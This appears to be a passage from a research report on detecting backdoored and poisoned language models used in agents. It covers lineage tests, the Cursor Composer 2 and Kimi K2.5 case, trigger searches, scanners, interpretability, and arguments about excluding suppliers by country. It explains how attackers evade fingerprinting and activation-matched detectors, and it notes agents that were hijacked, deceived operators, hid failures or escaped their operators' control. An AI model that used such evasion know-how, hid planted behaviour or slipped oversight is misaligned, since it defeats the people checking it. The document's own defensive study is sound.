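The parents usually descend from one base model and are almost identical, which would make the shares $\alpha_i$ hard to estimate. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 lets the tool work with the small differences between parents instead. The maker of Monarch-7B had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the reviewer has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading shares.

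When a model is available only as an online service, the reviewer can compare outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and count how often both produce the same next token. They then compare the suspect with unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with its possible parent on, say, 45% of prompts and with the closest control model on 30%, the test reports a match provided the gap is too large to be chance. The choice of controls matters, because two medical models may agree often just from being trained on similar textbooks.

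| Test | Needs | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' parameters | 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 design | Found all 69 related pairs |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both models' parameters | 45 pairs of small language models | Separated 21 related pairs from 24 unrelated ones without error |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the parameters | 13 models with documented parents, and 107 unrelated pairs | Named the right parent for all 13, with no false matches |
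| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to prompts | More than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters | 5 to 10% of reported matches were wrong, and 10 to 20% of real ones went unreported |

The perfect scores come from small tests. The tool made no false matches in 107 comparisons, but it could still have a false-match rate of almost 3%. At that rate, checking a model against all 37 base models in the database would produce about one false match on average. Bin Adil and Aamir treat a false accusation as the worst mistake their tool can make, so it gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. The tool found no match for a model whose maker had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48, although the parent model was in the test.

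A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated models are. In 2025, an anonymous group compared how parameters vary across layers and reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which makes 0.927 look suspicious. But Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis during the dispute.

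### What lineage tests miss

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its parameters, which defeats three of the four kinds of evidence that Bin Adil and Aamir use, though the fourth can still raise suspicion. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely bypassed ten recent methods for proving ownership of a model while keeping the model useful. Nikolić and colleagues do not study deliberate evasion. Ordinary training can also make a model's origin harder to identify. Some existing methods weaken when a model continues training on very different text, according to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026).

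Two models can also share a problem without sharing any parameters. Makers often release several sizes of a model, trained separately but in much the same way. If poisoned text got into the maker's data, all the sizes may have learned from it. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, studied more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier tests often confuse such siblings with models from unrelated makers. Their own test compares how the overall magnitude of the parameters changes from layer to layer in each model, and it separated siblings from unrelated models more clearly.

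The most important gap for agents is distillation, in which a new model learns from a teacher's outputs. A student that starts from fresh random values inherits no parameters, so parameter-based tests classify it as unrelated to its teacher. But it can still learn a harmful action from the teacher's traces, as the environment-poisoning experiment showed. A reviewer could therefore correctly conclude that two models share no ancestor and still miss how the behaviour spread. Comparing outputs may help. The method in *TokenPrint* (2026) also works on models with no parameters in common and needs only 250 runs per model, but it is meant to suggest connections for further study rather than prove them.

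### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer discovered this within hours by intercepting traffic from Cursor's software and finding an identifier that contained Kimi's name. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery.

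Cursor soon confirmed it. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", and another executive said that about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model had gone into the base, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and says the company chose it after testing coding ability internally and comparing how well it would run in production. Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same version of Kimi.

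There is no public evidence that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, and Cursor did nothing unusual by building on it. The security problem was that customers could not include the base model in their own reviews. If a researcher had reported a flaw in Kimi that week, a company using Composer 2 would not have known that it might be affected. Cursor trained the model further on code and then applied reinforcement learning, but this would not have guaranteed the removal of a backdoor. These are larger versions of the steps that failed to remove the backdoors in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, and whether they would fail at Cursor's scale is unknown.

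Lineage tests would have been of limited help to those customers. Cursor offered Composer 2 as a service, so they could not run tests that need its parameters. Comparing outputs might have worked, but the largest models in the study by Nikolić and colleagues had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. The base model came to light because Cursor had failed to hide the identifier. A contract requiring suppliers to name the base model and its exact version, and to announce any change, would be more dependable than relying on such mistakes.

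### What a verified identity leaves unknown

A reviewer can confirm every hash, signature and ancestor and still approve a backdoored model. The maker may have planted the backdoor, an employee may have planted it secretly, or the model may have learned it from unnoticed poisoned text. In all three cases the maker would publish and sign the file as usual. To look for a backdoor, the reviewer has to test the model's behaviour or examine its parameters.

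Reviewers who know exactly which model they have can use other people's test results. If a laboratory has tested a model and published the file's hash, anyone with a matching file can rely on the results as much as they trust the laboratory. The results apply less well to models derived from it, because later training can add new problems.

Knowing a model's lineage is most useful after someone finds a flaw in its base model. Nikolić and colleagues describe an organisation that learns of a problem in a base model and has to find every model in use that derives from it. If 50 models derive from it and nobody recorded their lineage, a test that misses 10 to 20% of real matches would leave 5 to 10 of them in service.

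## Testing the finished model for planted behaviour

Knowing a model's lineage helps after someone has found a flaw. Some people would rather start by having reviewers look for flaws in the finished model. A backdoor can harm an agent's users only if it is in the model they use, whether it came from a bad trace, a tampered website or the base model, so a good enough test of the finished model would cover all three entry points.

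Testing also works when the training data is unavailable. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and that someone auditing a downloaded model never had the training data. A company that treats its training data as a trade secret can still let an outside laboratory test the model. Tests can also catch harmful behaviour that nobody planted, such as the leaks Dixit measured in models trained on harmless traces.

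### Querying the model or reading its parameters

Some tests require only querying the model. For the kettle agent, a tester could invent a customer with a fake address, run thousands of shopping tasks, and log whether the agent ever sends the address anywhere but the shop. Even someone who only rents the agent as an online service can do this. Such tests work well for behaviour that shows up often. Banerjee and Aarne expect standard evaluations to catch a constant political slant fairly easily, and benchmarks to reveal when an attacker has made a model less capable.

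Backdoors are harder to find this way. If a share $q$ of the test inputs contains the trigger, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If one page in 100,000 contains the trigger, 10,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. The attacker also has some control over $q$. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that require several conditions at once. One condition might be a company name that never comes up in the developer's own tests, in which case $q$ is zero and more testing of the same kind doesn't help.

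Other tests examine the model's parameters and activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. These tests might detect signs of a backdoor even if no one has found the trigger, but they require the model file.

### Searching for the trigger

ToxScreen is a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues built it to measure whether a reviewer can find a trigger under realistic conditions. The reviewer has the parameters and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and cannot be sure the model has a backdoor. Depending on the model, the trigger makes it answer harmful requests, label them as safe, turn strongly negative in tone, or disparage one famous person.

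Three of the tested search methods use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. They start with a short string of tokens and repeatedly swap tokens to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. None of the three recovered a planted trigger, and they found jailbreaks instead. A model's safeguards have many weak points, and a search scored only on misbehaviour can end at any of them.

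A much simpler method did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This takes about 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. This is true only if "effective" means that the trigger works much better than a random token. One trigger made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with 97% of harmful requests, and it ranked first. But in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens also changed the label, so ranking first was uninformative. In another test on a Qwen model of that size, the trigger ranked 345th.

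The more important limitation is that the team had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. They also inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that an effective trigger usually stands out once somebody tries it, but a real reviewer would first have to think of trying it.

The difficulty of finding a trigger depends on its length. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger less than a fifth of the time. A reviewer could instead test the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million responses. But there are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers, and the triggers in the web experiments by Boisvert and colleagues were far longer than two tokens. Some backdoors in ToxScreen have no trigger phrase and respond to a subject or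 a style of writing. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers in practice would depend on the model recognizing its situation, which no list of tokens would cover.

They did find a promising way to tell triggers from jailbreaks. Let $B$ be a number that measures how strongly the model's internal refusal mechanism is engaged, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $x$ the input. The team computes

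$$\sigma(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma(x \text{ without } c)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how tightly the refusal is coupled to both the input and the parameters, and $c$ is a candidate trigger. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, so $\sigma$ drops and $\rho$ is low. Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the team's description of the method gives a stricter cutoff of 0.70. A reviewer testing an unknown model would have to choose the cutoff in advance, without knowing which candidates are planted triggers.

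Backdoors also changed ordinary test scores. Some shifted a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10% compared with the same model fine-tuned without the poisoned data. A reviewer usually won't have that unpoisoned model for comparison.

### Getting the model to leak its own poison

When candidate triggers are hard to come up with, the model itself may be able to supply them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built a scanner on this idea. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from, and that a trigger has distinctive effects inside the model.

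The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, then lets it continue the text. In models poisoned to respond to a particular tag, this often produced a complete poisoned example, including the trigger, according to AI News. The scanner then tests pieces of the leaked text as possible triggers and examines the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens influence the next step. When a piece is a real trigger, the heads process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, a pattern that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls a "double triangle". The model's output also becomes much less random, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. One would expect this from a backdoor that forces the same response whatever the user asked.

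Unlike the ToxScreen look-up, the scanner can be run without specifying the trigger or the behaviour to look for. It works only if the model has memorised the poison and repeats it. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase in a fixed place, so it doesn't extend to scattered or moving triggers.

A later test suggests that leaks can be rare. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted a backdoor that made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. They then let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered it.

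This tested only the scanner's first step, on one backdoor, so it doesn't show that the whole scanner fails. The backdoor was also a hard case because its trigger was an attitude rather than a fixed phrase. At one relevant text in 512, a reviewer who generated 5,000 texts would expect about ten relevant ones, but would still have to recognize them among the rest.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

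Haselhorst and colleagues' own method for finding the relevant texts, activation-matched fine-tuning, ranked the Harry Potter question second out of the 512.

The reviewer starts with a public model that they believe is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitator learns how the suspect handles everyday requests. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The reviewer then gives both models a broad set of new prompts and looks for those on which they differ most. One version of the score is

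$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{imitator}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ at the end of prompt $x$. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process alike scores close to zero.

Prompts related to the trigger also score high. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not set off the Voldemort backdoor, but as a group they scored about six standard deviations above the average. A reviewer who saw Harry Potter at the top of the list would know to investigate that topic. ToxScreen contains a similar case, in which a backdoor tied to one American politician also responded to the names of others.

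The team tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of which had planted backdoors. They scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every model. The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on a measure of the top ten groups, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02. The method also picked out a model trained to underperform on multiple-choice questions. It did worse on suspected political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where no relevant group reached the top ten.

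These results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the team asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. When the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related prompts that would point to it. In two models with such triggers, requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks scored highest, which suggested that someone had tampered with the safeguards but did not reveal the trigger.

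The choice of clean model matters too. When the team used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen model, the top-ten scores for two backdoors fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less. The method therefore works best when reviewers first identify which model the suspect model was derived from and find a related model they trust.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to stay close to a clean one. On the Harry Potter model, the most successful attempt moved the telltale group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues take this to suggest that evading the method means sacrificing the backdoor. That may be too optimistic for agents, since an attacker who can target thousands of users might accept a 13% success rate.

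The output is a ranking, so even a clean model has a top ten. Before rejecting a model, a reviewer would need to know how strange a clean model's top ten usually looks.

### The detector that flagged almost everything

Boisvert and colleagues tested a weight-based detector, Watch the Weights, on agents built from base models whose backdoors had survived clean fine-tuning. None of the tests described above involved agents carrying out tasks.

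The detector starts by subtracting one set of parameters from another:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

It then reduces this difference to a few main directions in which training changed the model. It runs the model on clean examples and records how strongly the activations line up with those directions, which sets the normal range. When the agent is in use, the detector flags any task whose activations fall outside that range.

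| | Triggered tasks flagged | Clean tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 100% | 97% |
| WebArena | 100% | 100% |

On WebArena, the detector flagged every task, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell triggered tasks from clean ones. The τ-bench result is hardly better. If 10 of 1,000 customer-service tasks contained the trigger, the detector would flag all 10 along with about 960 clean ones.

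Boisvert and colleagues blame the clean examples used for calibration. For τ-bench, they drew 1,000 examples from the clean fine-tuning data, which was mostly general tool use. The detector learned that general tool use was normal and flagged legitimate airline tasks as suspicious because they looked different.

This explanation is convincing for τ-bench but less complete for the web tasks. For those, the team calibrated on 10,000 traces that another group had collected on WebArena's own sites, and the false-alarm rate was even higher. The traces must have differed from the test tasks in some other way, perhaps in how the agents worked or how the software recorded them. If such a small difference can ruin the calibration, a developer would need clean examples that closely match the agent's real work, and would have to replace them whenever that work changed.

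The subtraction requires a version of the model from before the attack, which the developer may not have. If a developer downloads a backdoored model, fine-tunes it on clean data and subtracts the downloaded model from the result, most of the backdoor cancels out because it is in both.

### Where interpretability stands

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal activity means. If it succeeded completely, a reviewer could find a backdoor by examining the model's parameters, without having to guess its trigger. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a field that has alternated between hope and disappointment. From 2023, researchers had early success breaking a model's activity into "features", each of which seemed to represent one concept. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different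 features from the same model, and many features turned out to be vaguer than they had seemed.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on models with a known, harmless backdoor, in which a trigger phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a model with 8 billion parameters, some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but many of these did not control the behaviour, and switching them off changed little. Others did control it, and switching off one selected set cut the rate of French responses from 82% to 3%.

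The team also trained the autoencoders on text without the trigger, which is closer to a real audit. These autoencoders still produced features that responded to the trigger and features that could make the model write in French, but they did not show how the trigger led to the switch. The test was still easier than a real audit because the team used triggered prompts to pick out the relevant features. Their attempts on a model with 24 billion parameters did not work reliably.

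Earlier research on the same models found that the triggers take over components the models already use for ordinary language. This makes it harder to find a backdoor by looking for a separate component. For example, an agent that leaks addresses might do so with the same components it uses to fill in a delivery form.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recently argued that most neurons in large models are understandable after all. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions he examined in one 32-billion-parameter model have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work solid but overstated in places. Even if the estimate is right, a reviewer could know the function of every neuron involved in a leak and find nothing unusual about any of them until the trigger appears.

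Another approach translates activations into plain text. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, one copy of Claude describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains the right information, but nobody can directly check whether the description is accurate. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. A reviewer's problem is similar, except that these researchers had already noticed the behaviour.

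Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that his team is giving less priority to explaining models completely, which has proved difficult, and more to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Turning activations into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its production monitoring on it, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence. An outside reviewer, who usually has less access to the model and less experience with it, should not expect to do better.

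### What a clean result justifies

A positive result can be close to conclusive. If a scanner produces a phrase that makes an agent send data to a stranger, anyone with the model can try the phrase and see. A clean result is worth only as much as the test's ability to find a backdoor that is there. If $p$ is the probability of a backdoor before the test, $d$ the detection rate for whole models and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

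$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. A clean result lowers the probability to 2.7% if the test detects 50% of backdoors, but only to about 4.7% if it detects 10%. The ToxScreen look-up ranked the trigger first half the time, but only when the trigger was on the list.

Reviewers can estimate $d$ by planting harmless backdoors of several kinds in copies of the model and checking how many the test detects. Hughes and colleagues have released their models, which makes it easier to compare tests. As with planted traces, the estimate covers only the kinds of attack the reviewers thought of.

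Query tests can put an upper bound on how often an agent leaks data. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a leak, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it leaks in fewer than about 0.03% of tasks drawn from the same mix. This is good evidence against planted behaviour that is always on or easily triggered, and it would be reasonable to require this result of any agent before release. It provides almost no evidence about how the agent would respond to an attacker's chosen input, because the mix probably doesn't contain that input.

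A clean result therefore justifies using the model for work where a hidden backdoor could do only limited damage, but not giving the agent unrestricted access to customer data or dropping the other checks. Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating their method as a safety certificate, and Banerjee and Aarne want monitoring during use because developers may never be certain of a model's integrity. The list of permitted destinations for screening traces could also be enforced while the agent is live, which would block a leak to an unknown server even if every test had missed the backdoor.

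## Excluding suppliers by country or owner

The best argument for excluding suppliers by country or owner is that when tests can't rule out a hidden backdoor, a reviewer's opinion of a model depends mostly on how likely a backdoor was before testing. Identity checks can't rule out a backdoor that the maker planted, but the reviewer can still find out who controls the maker and which government can give it orders.

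A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of supplier could matter. Suppose a reviewer estimates a 5% chance of a backdoor in a model from a supplier that a hostile government could compel, and a 0.5% chance in a model from another supplier. Both models then pass a test that detects 10% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The chances fall only to about 4.7% and 0.47%, so the first model is still about ten times as likely to contain a backdoor. The test would have to detect about 91% of backdoors before passing it made the first model as safe as an untested model from the second supplier.

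The argument depends on the gap between 5% and 0.5%, which nobody has measured. Supporters of exclusion argue from law and motive. US Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin pointed out in a letter, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, that China's national security laws give its government wide latitude to obtain data from domestic companies. A company that can't refuse to hand over data may also be unable to refuse to secretly alter a model, though that would be a bigger demand.

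Dependence can also give a government leverage without any planted behaviour. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party influence and gives Chinese intelligence more targets, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

### The House chairs' report

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, argued for exclusion in November 2026. In their joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese open-weight models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

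The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March (Luong, 2026, *Two Loops*). If exclusion becomes necessary, it will be easier if it starts early.

The investigation lasted seven months. Its sources included hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. It also examined three companies:

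- **Airbnb** uses Alibaba's models in customer support. It had earlier said that its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models, and that it used a few Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.
- **Anysphere**, the maker of Cursor, built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.
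- **DoorDash** had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. It treats their outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks file hashes and allows only secure file formats, Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*.

Much of the chairs' evidence doesn't concern hidden behaviour. They cite *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), a September advisory in which the agencies accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. That doesn't show that these developers' models would sabotage a customer, though it may be a good reason to penalise the developers.

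The chairs also describe breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Excluding DeepSeek from the banks' own systems would not have stopped an attacker from using such a tool.

The chairs find that Chinese models can differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Moolenaar made a stronger claim in April, telling Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, that China's censorship regime trains these models and that they "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". Uren calls the chairs' account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy" because any AI system could have undetected flaws. He is right that this possibility doesn't set Chinese models apart, but who made a model still matters if some makers are more likely than others to have planted such flaws.

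According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairs' 12 recommendations would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. An ordinary online shop could still use the models. Besides these exclusions, the chairs want an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a programme to build American open-weight ones.

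### Exclusions already in law

Section 1532 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days from enactment to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, from the department's systems. The section also bars contractors from using such AI in their work for the department. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case, according to ETO, a research project that tracks AI laws.

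It is less clear how far the ban extends beyond DeepSeek. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a summary in ETO's AGORA database, describes "covered artificial intelligence" as AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and High Flyer's associates. It lists a separate term, "covered artificial intelligence companies", for companies that appear on certain lists or are subject to foreign influence. In *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Congressional Research Service interprets the prohibition as also covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Freshfields considers DeepSeek and High Flyer the main targets, but warns that the full definition requires contractors to investigate a model's origins and ownership. Section 6604 of the act also prohibits DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies'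 systems.

The Department of Homeland Security separately ordered civilian agencies in the summer of 2026 to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had, and published the order in October. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Many contractors must now make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have used any of these products for the government, and report any they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

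Some bans are older and narrower. The Navy, NASA, Texas and Virginia were among those that restricted DeepSeek after its models became popular in early 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025 because they were worried about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). None of these measures stops private companies from using DeepSeek for their own business.

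Most of DHS's reasons are about data reaching China. DeepSeek stores data on Chinese servers, collects personal details from users, and receives whatever officials type into it. These are good reasons to keep officials off DeepSeek's own service, but they apply much less to a downloaded model that an agency runs on its own isolated machines. The case for excluding such a model depends mainly on what the model itself might do.

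### What government evaluations found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results on security and bias:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
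- With a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The first two findings are weak safeguards that any attacker could exploit, and the third is a bias that ordinary questions can reveal, so none of them is a planted backdoor.

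Weak resistance to hijacking does matter for training data, though. If a developer used such a model as a teacher, tampered websites would probably mislead it more often, and more poisoned traces would end up in the dataset. A reviewer can reject the model as a teacher for this reason without deciding whether its maker is hostile.

CAISI's later findings are more mixed. It found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. Like the earlier ones, these findings concern safeguards rather than planted behaviour.

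A tester could easily miss behaviour that depends on the input. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Someone who tested it only in English would have seen little of this. CAISI found the censorship because Chinese was an obvious language to try, whereas a secret trigger would be much harder to guess.

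Benchmarks for jailbreaks or political bias aren't designed to find secret triggers, so they provide little evidence either way about backdoors. Their results don't support treating Chinese models as confirmed cases of sabotage. A government that wanted to argue publicly that a model was sabotaged could release a trigger and let others test it on the same model file.

### The case against judging by origin

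A hostile government can tamper with a model without owning its supplier. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional attack in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers break into a leading AI company and poison public code that its next model will learn from. The company's coding agent then writes exploitable bugs into American software. A ban on Chinese suppliers would not stop this attack or keep tampered web pages from misleading an American teacher model. It might even make such attacks more attractive, because if government agencies all moved to a few approved American models, each would be a more valuable target.

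Rules based on origin also require reliable information about a model's lineage, which is often missing. Cursor did not initially tell customers that Composer 2's base model was Chinese. If a vendor similarly failed to disclose that its product was based on DeepSeek, a government contractor using it could make a reasonable inquiry and truthfully report that it found nothing. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, but a change of owner doesn't alter what a model has already learned. An effective ban would therefore need the same disclosure and lineage checks as a review that starts with the base model.

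Even with full disclosure, somebody has to decide which models count as Chinese. Microsoft built Fara1.5 from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, using a teacher that ran on an OpenAI model. A rule based only on the supplier would allow Fara1.5 because Microsoft is American, but a rule that covered every model it was built from would exclude it. It is harder to classify a model that learned from a Chinese teacher's traces but inherited none of its parameters. According to the chairs, American companies also influence Chinese models by helping to supply their training data.

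A country label also hides differences between suppliers. GLM-5.2 seems to resist hijacking better than other Chinese models, and a rule that treats them all alike gives a maker no reward for improving. Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by Chinese-powered agents, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But American models can misbehave as well. In some incidents at American companies, agents escaped their operators' control, and Reuters found no evidence that the Chinese-powered agents had done so.

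Exclusion is incomplete, as these objections show, but a model's origin still matters. A maker controls the whole training process and can try a backdoor repeatedly until it works, whereas an outsider who poisons public data depends on the developer collecting that data and not filtering it out. A reviewer may therefore reasonably consider a backdoor more likely when the maker itself might be hostile. But it would be a mistake to treat an approved maker's model as if it had passed a test.

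### What exclusion costs

Developers who need a downloadable model give up some of the most capable ones if they exclude Chinese suppliers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The House chairs themselves find that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Many tasks don't need the newest model, though, and an older one would probably be good enough for a shopping agent.

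The gap between open and closed models depends on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The Straits Times reports that NIST later called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for such tasks and put it around four months behind leading American systems. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Z.ai's models seem to be closer to the American frontier, so excluding DeepSeek alone, as current US rules mostly do, probably sacrifices less capability than excluding every Chinese developer.

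Price may matter more. American models can cost companies up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when used as online services, according to figures Uren cites from the chairs' report. In August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, because they can easily switch to a cheaper model, but its figures leave out companies that run models on their own machines.

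Comparing models by price per token can exaggerate the difference in cost, because some models need more tokens or more attempts to finish a task. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. That result is more than a year old, so a company deciding now should measure the cost per completed task on its own work.

Excluding a supplier can also leave a developer with a model that is harder to inspect. If a developer replaces Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, with a closed American one, outside reviewers can no longer examine the parameters and may have to rely on the maker's tests. The developer also can no longer keep customer data from the model's maker by running a downloaded copy privately. Switching to another open-weight model avoids both problems.

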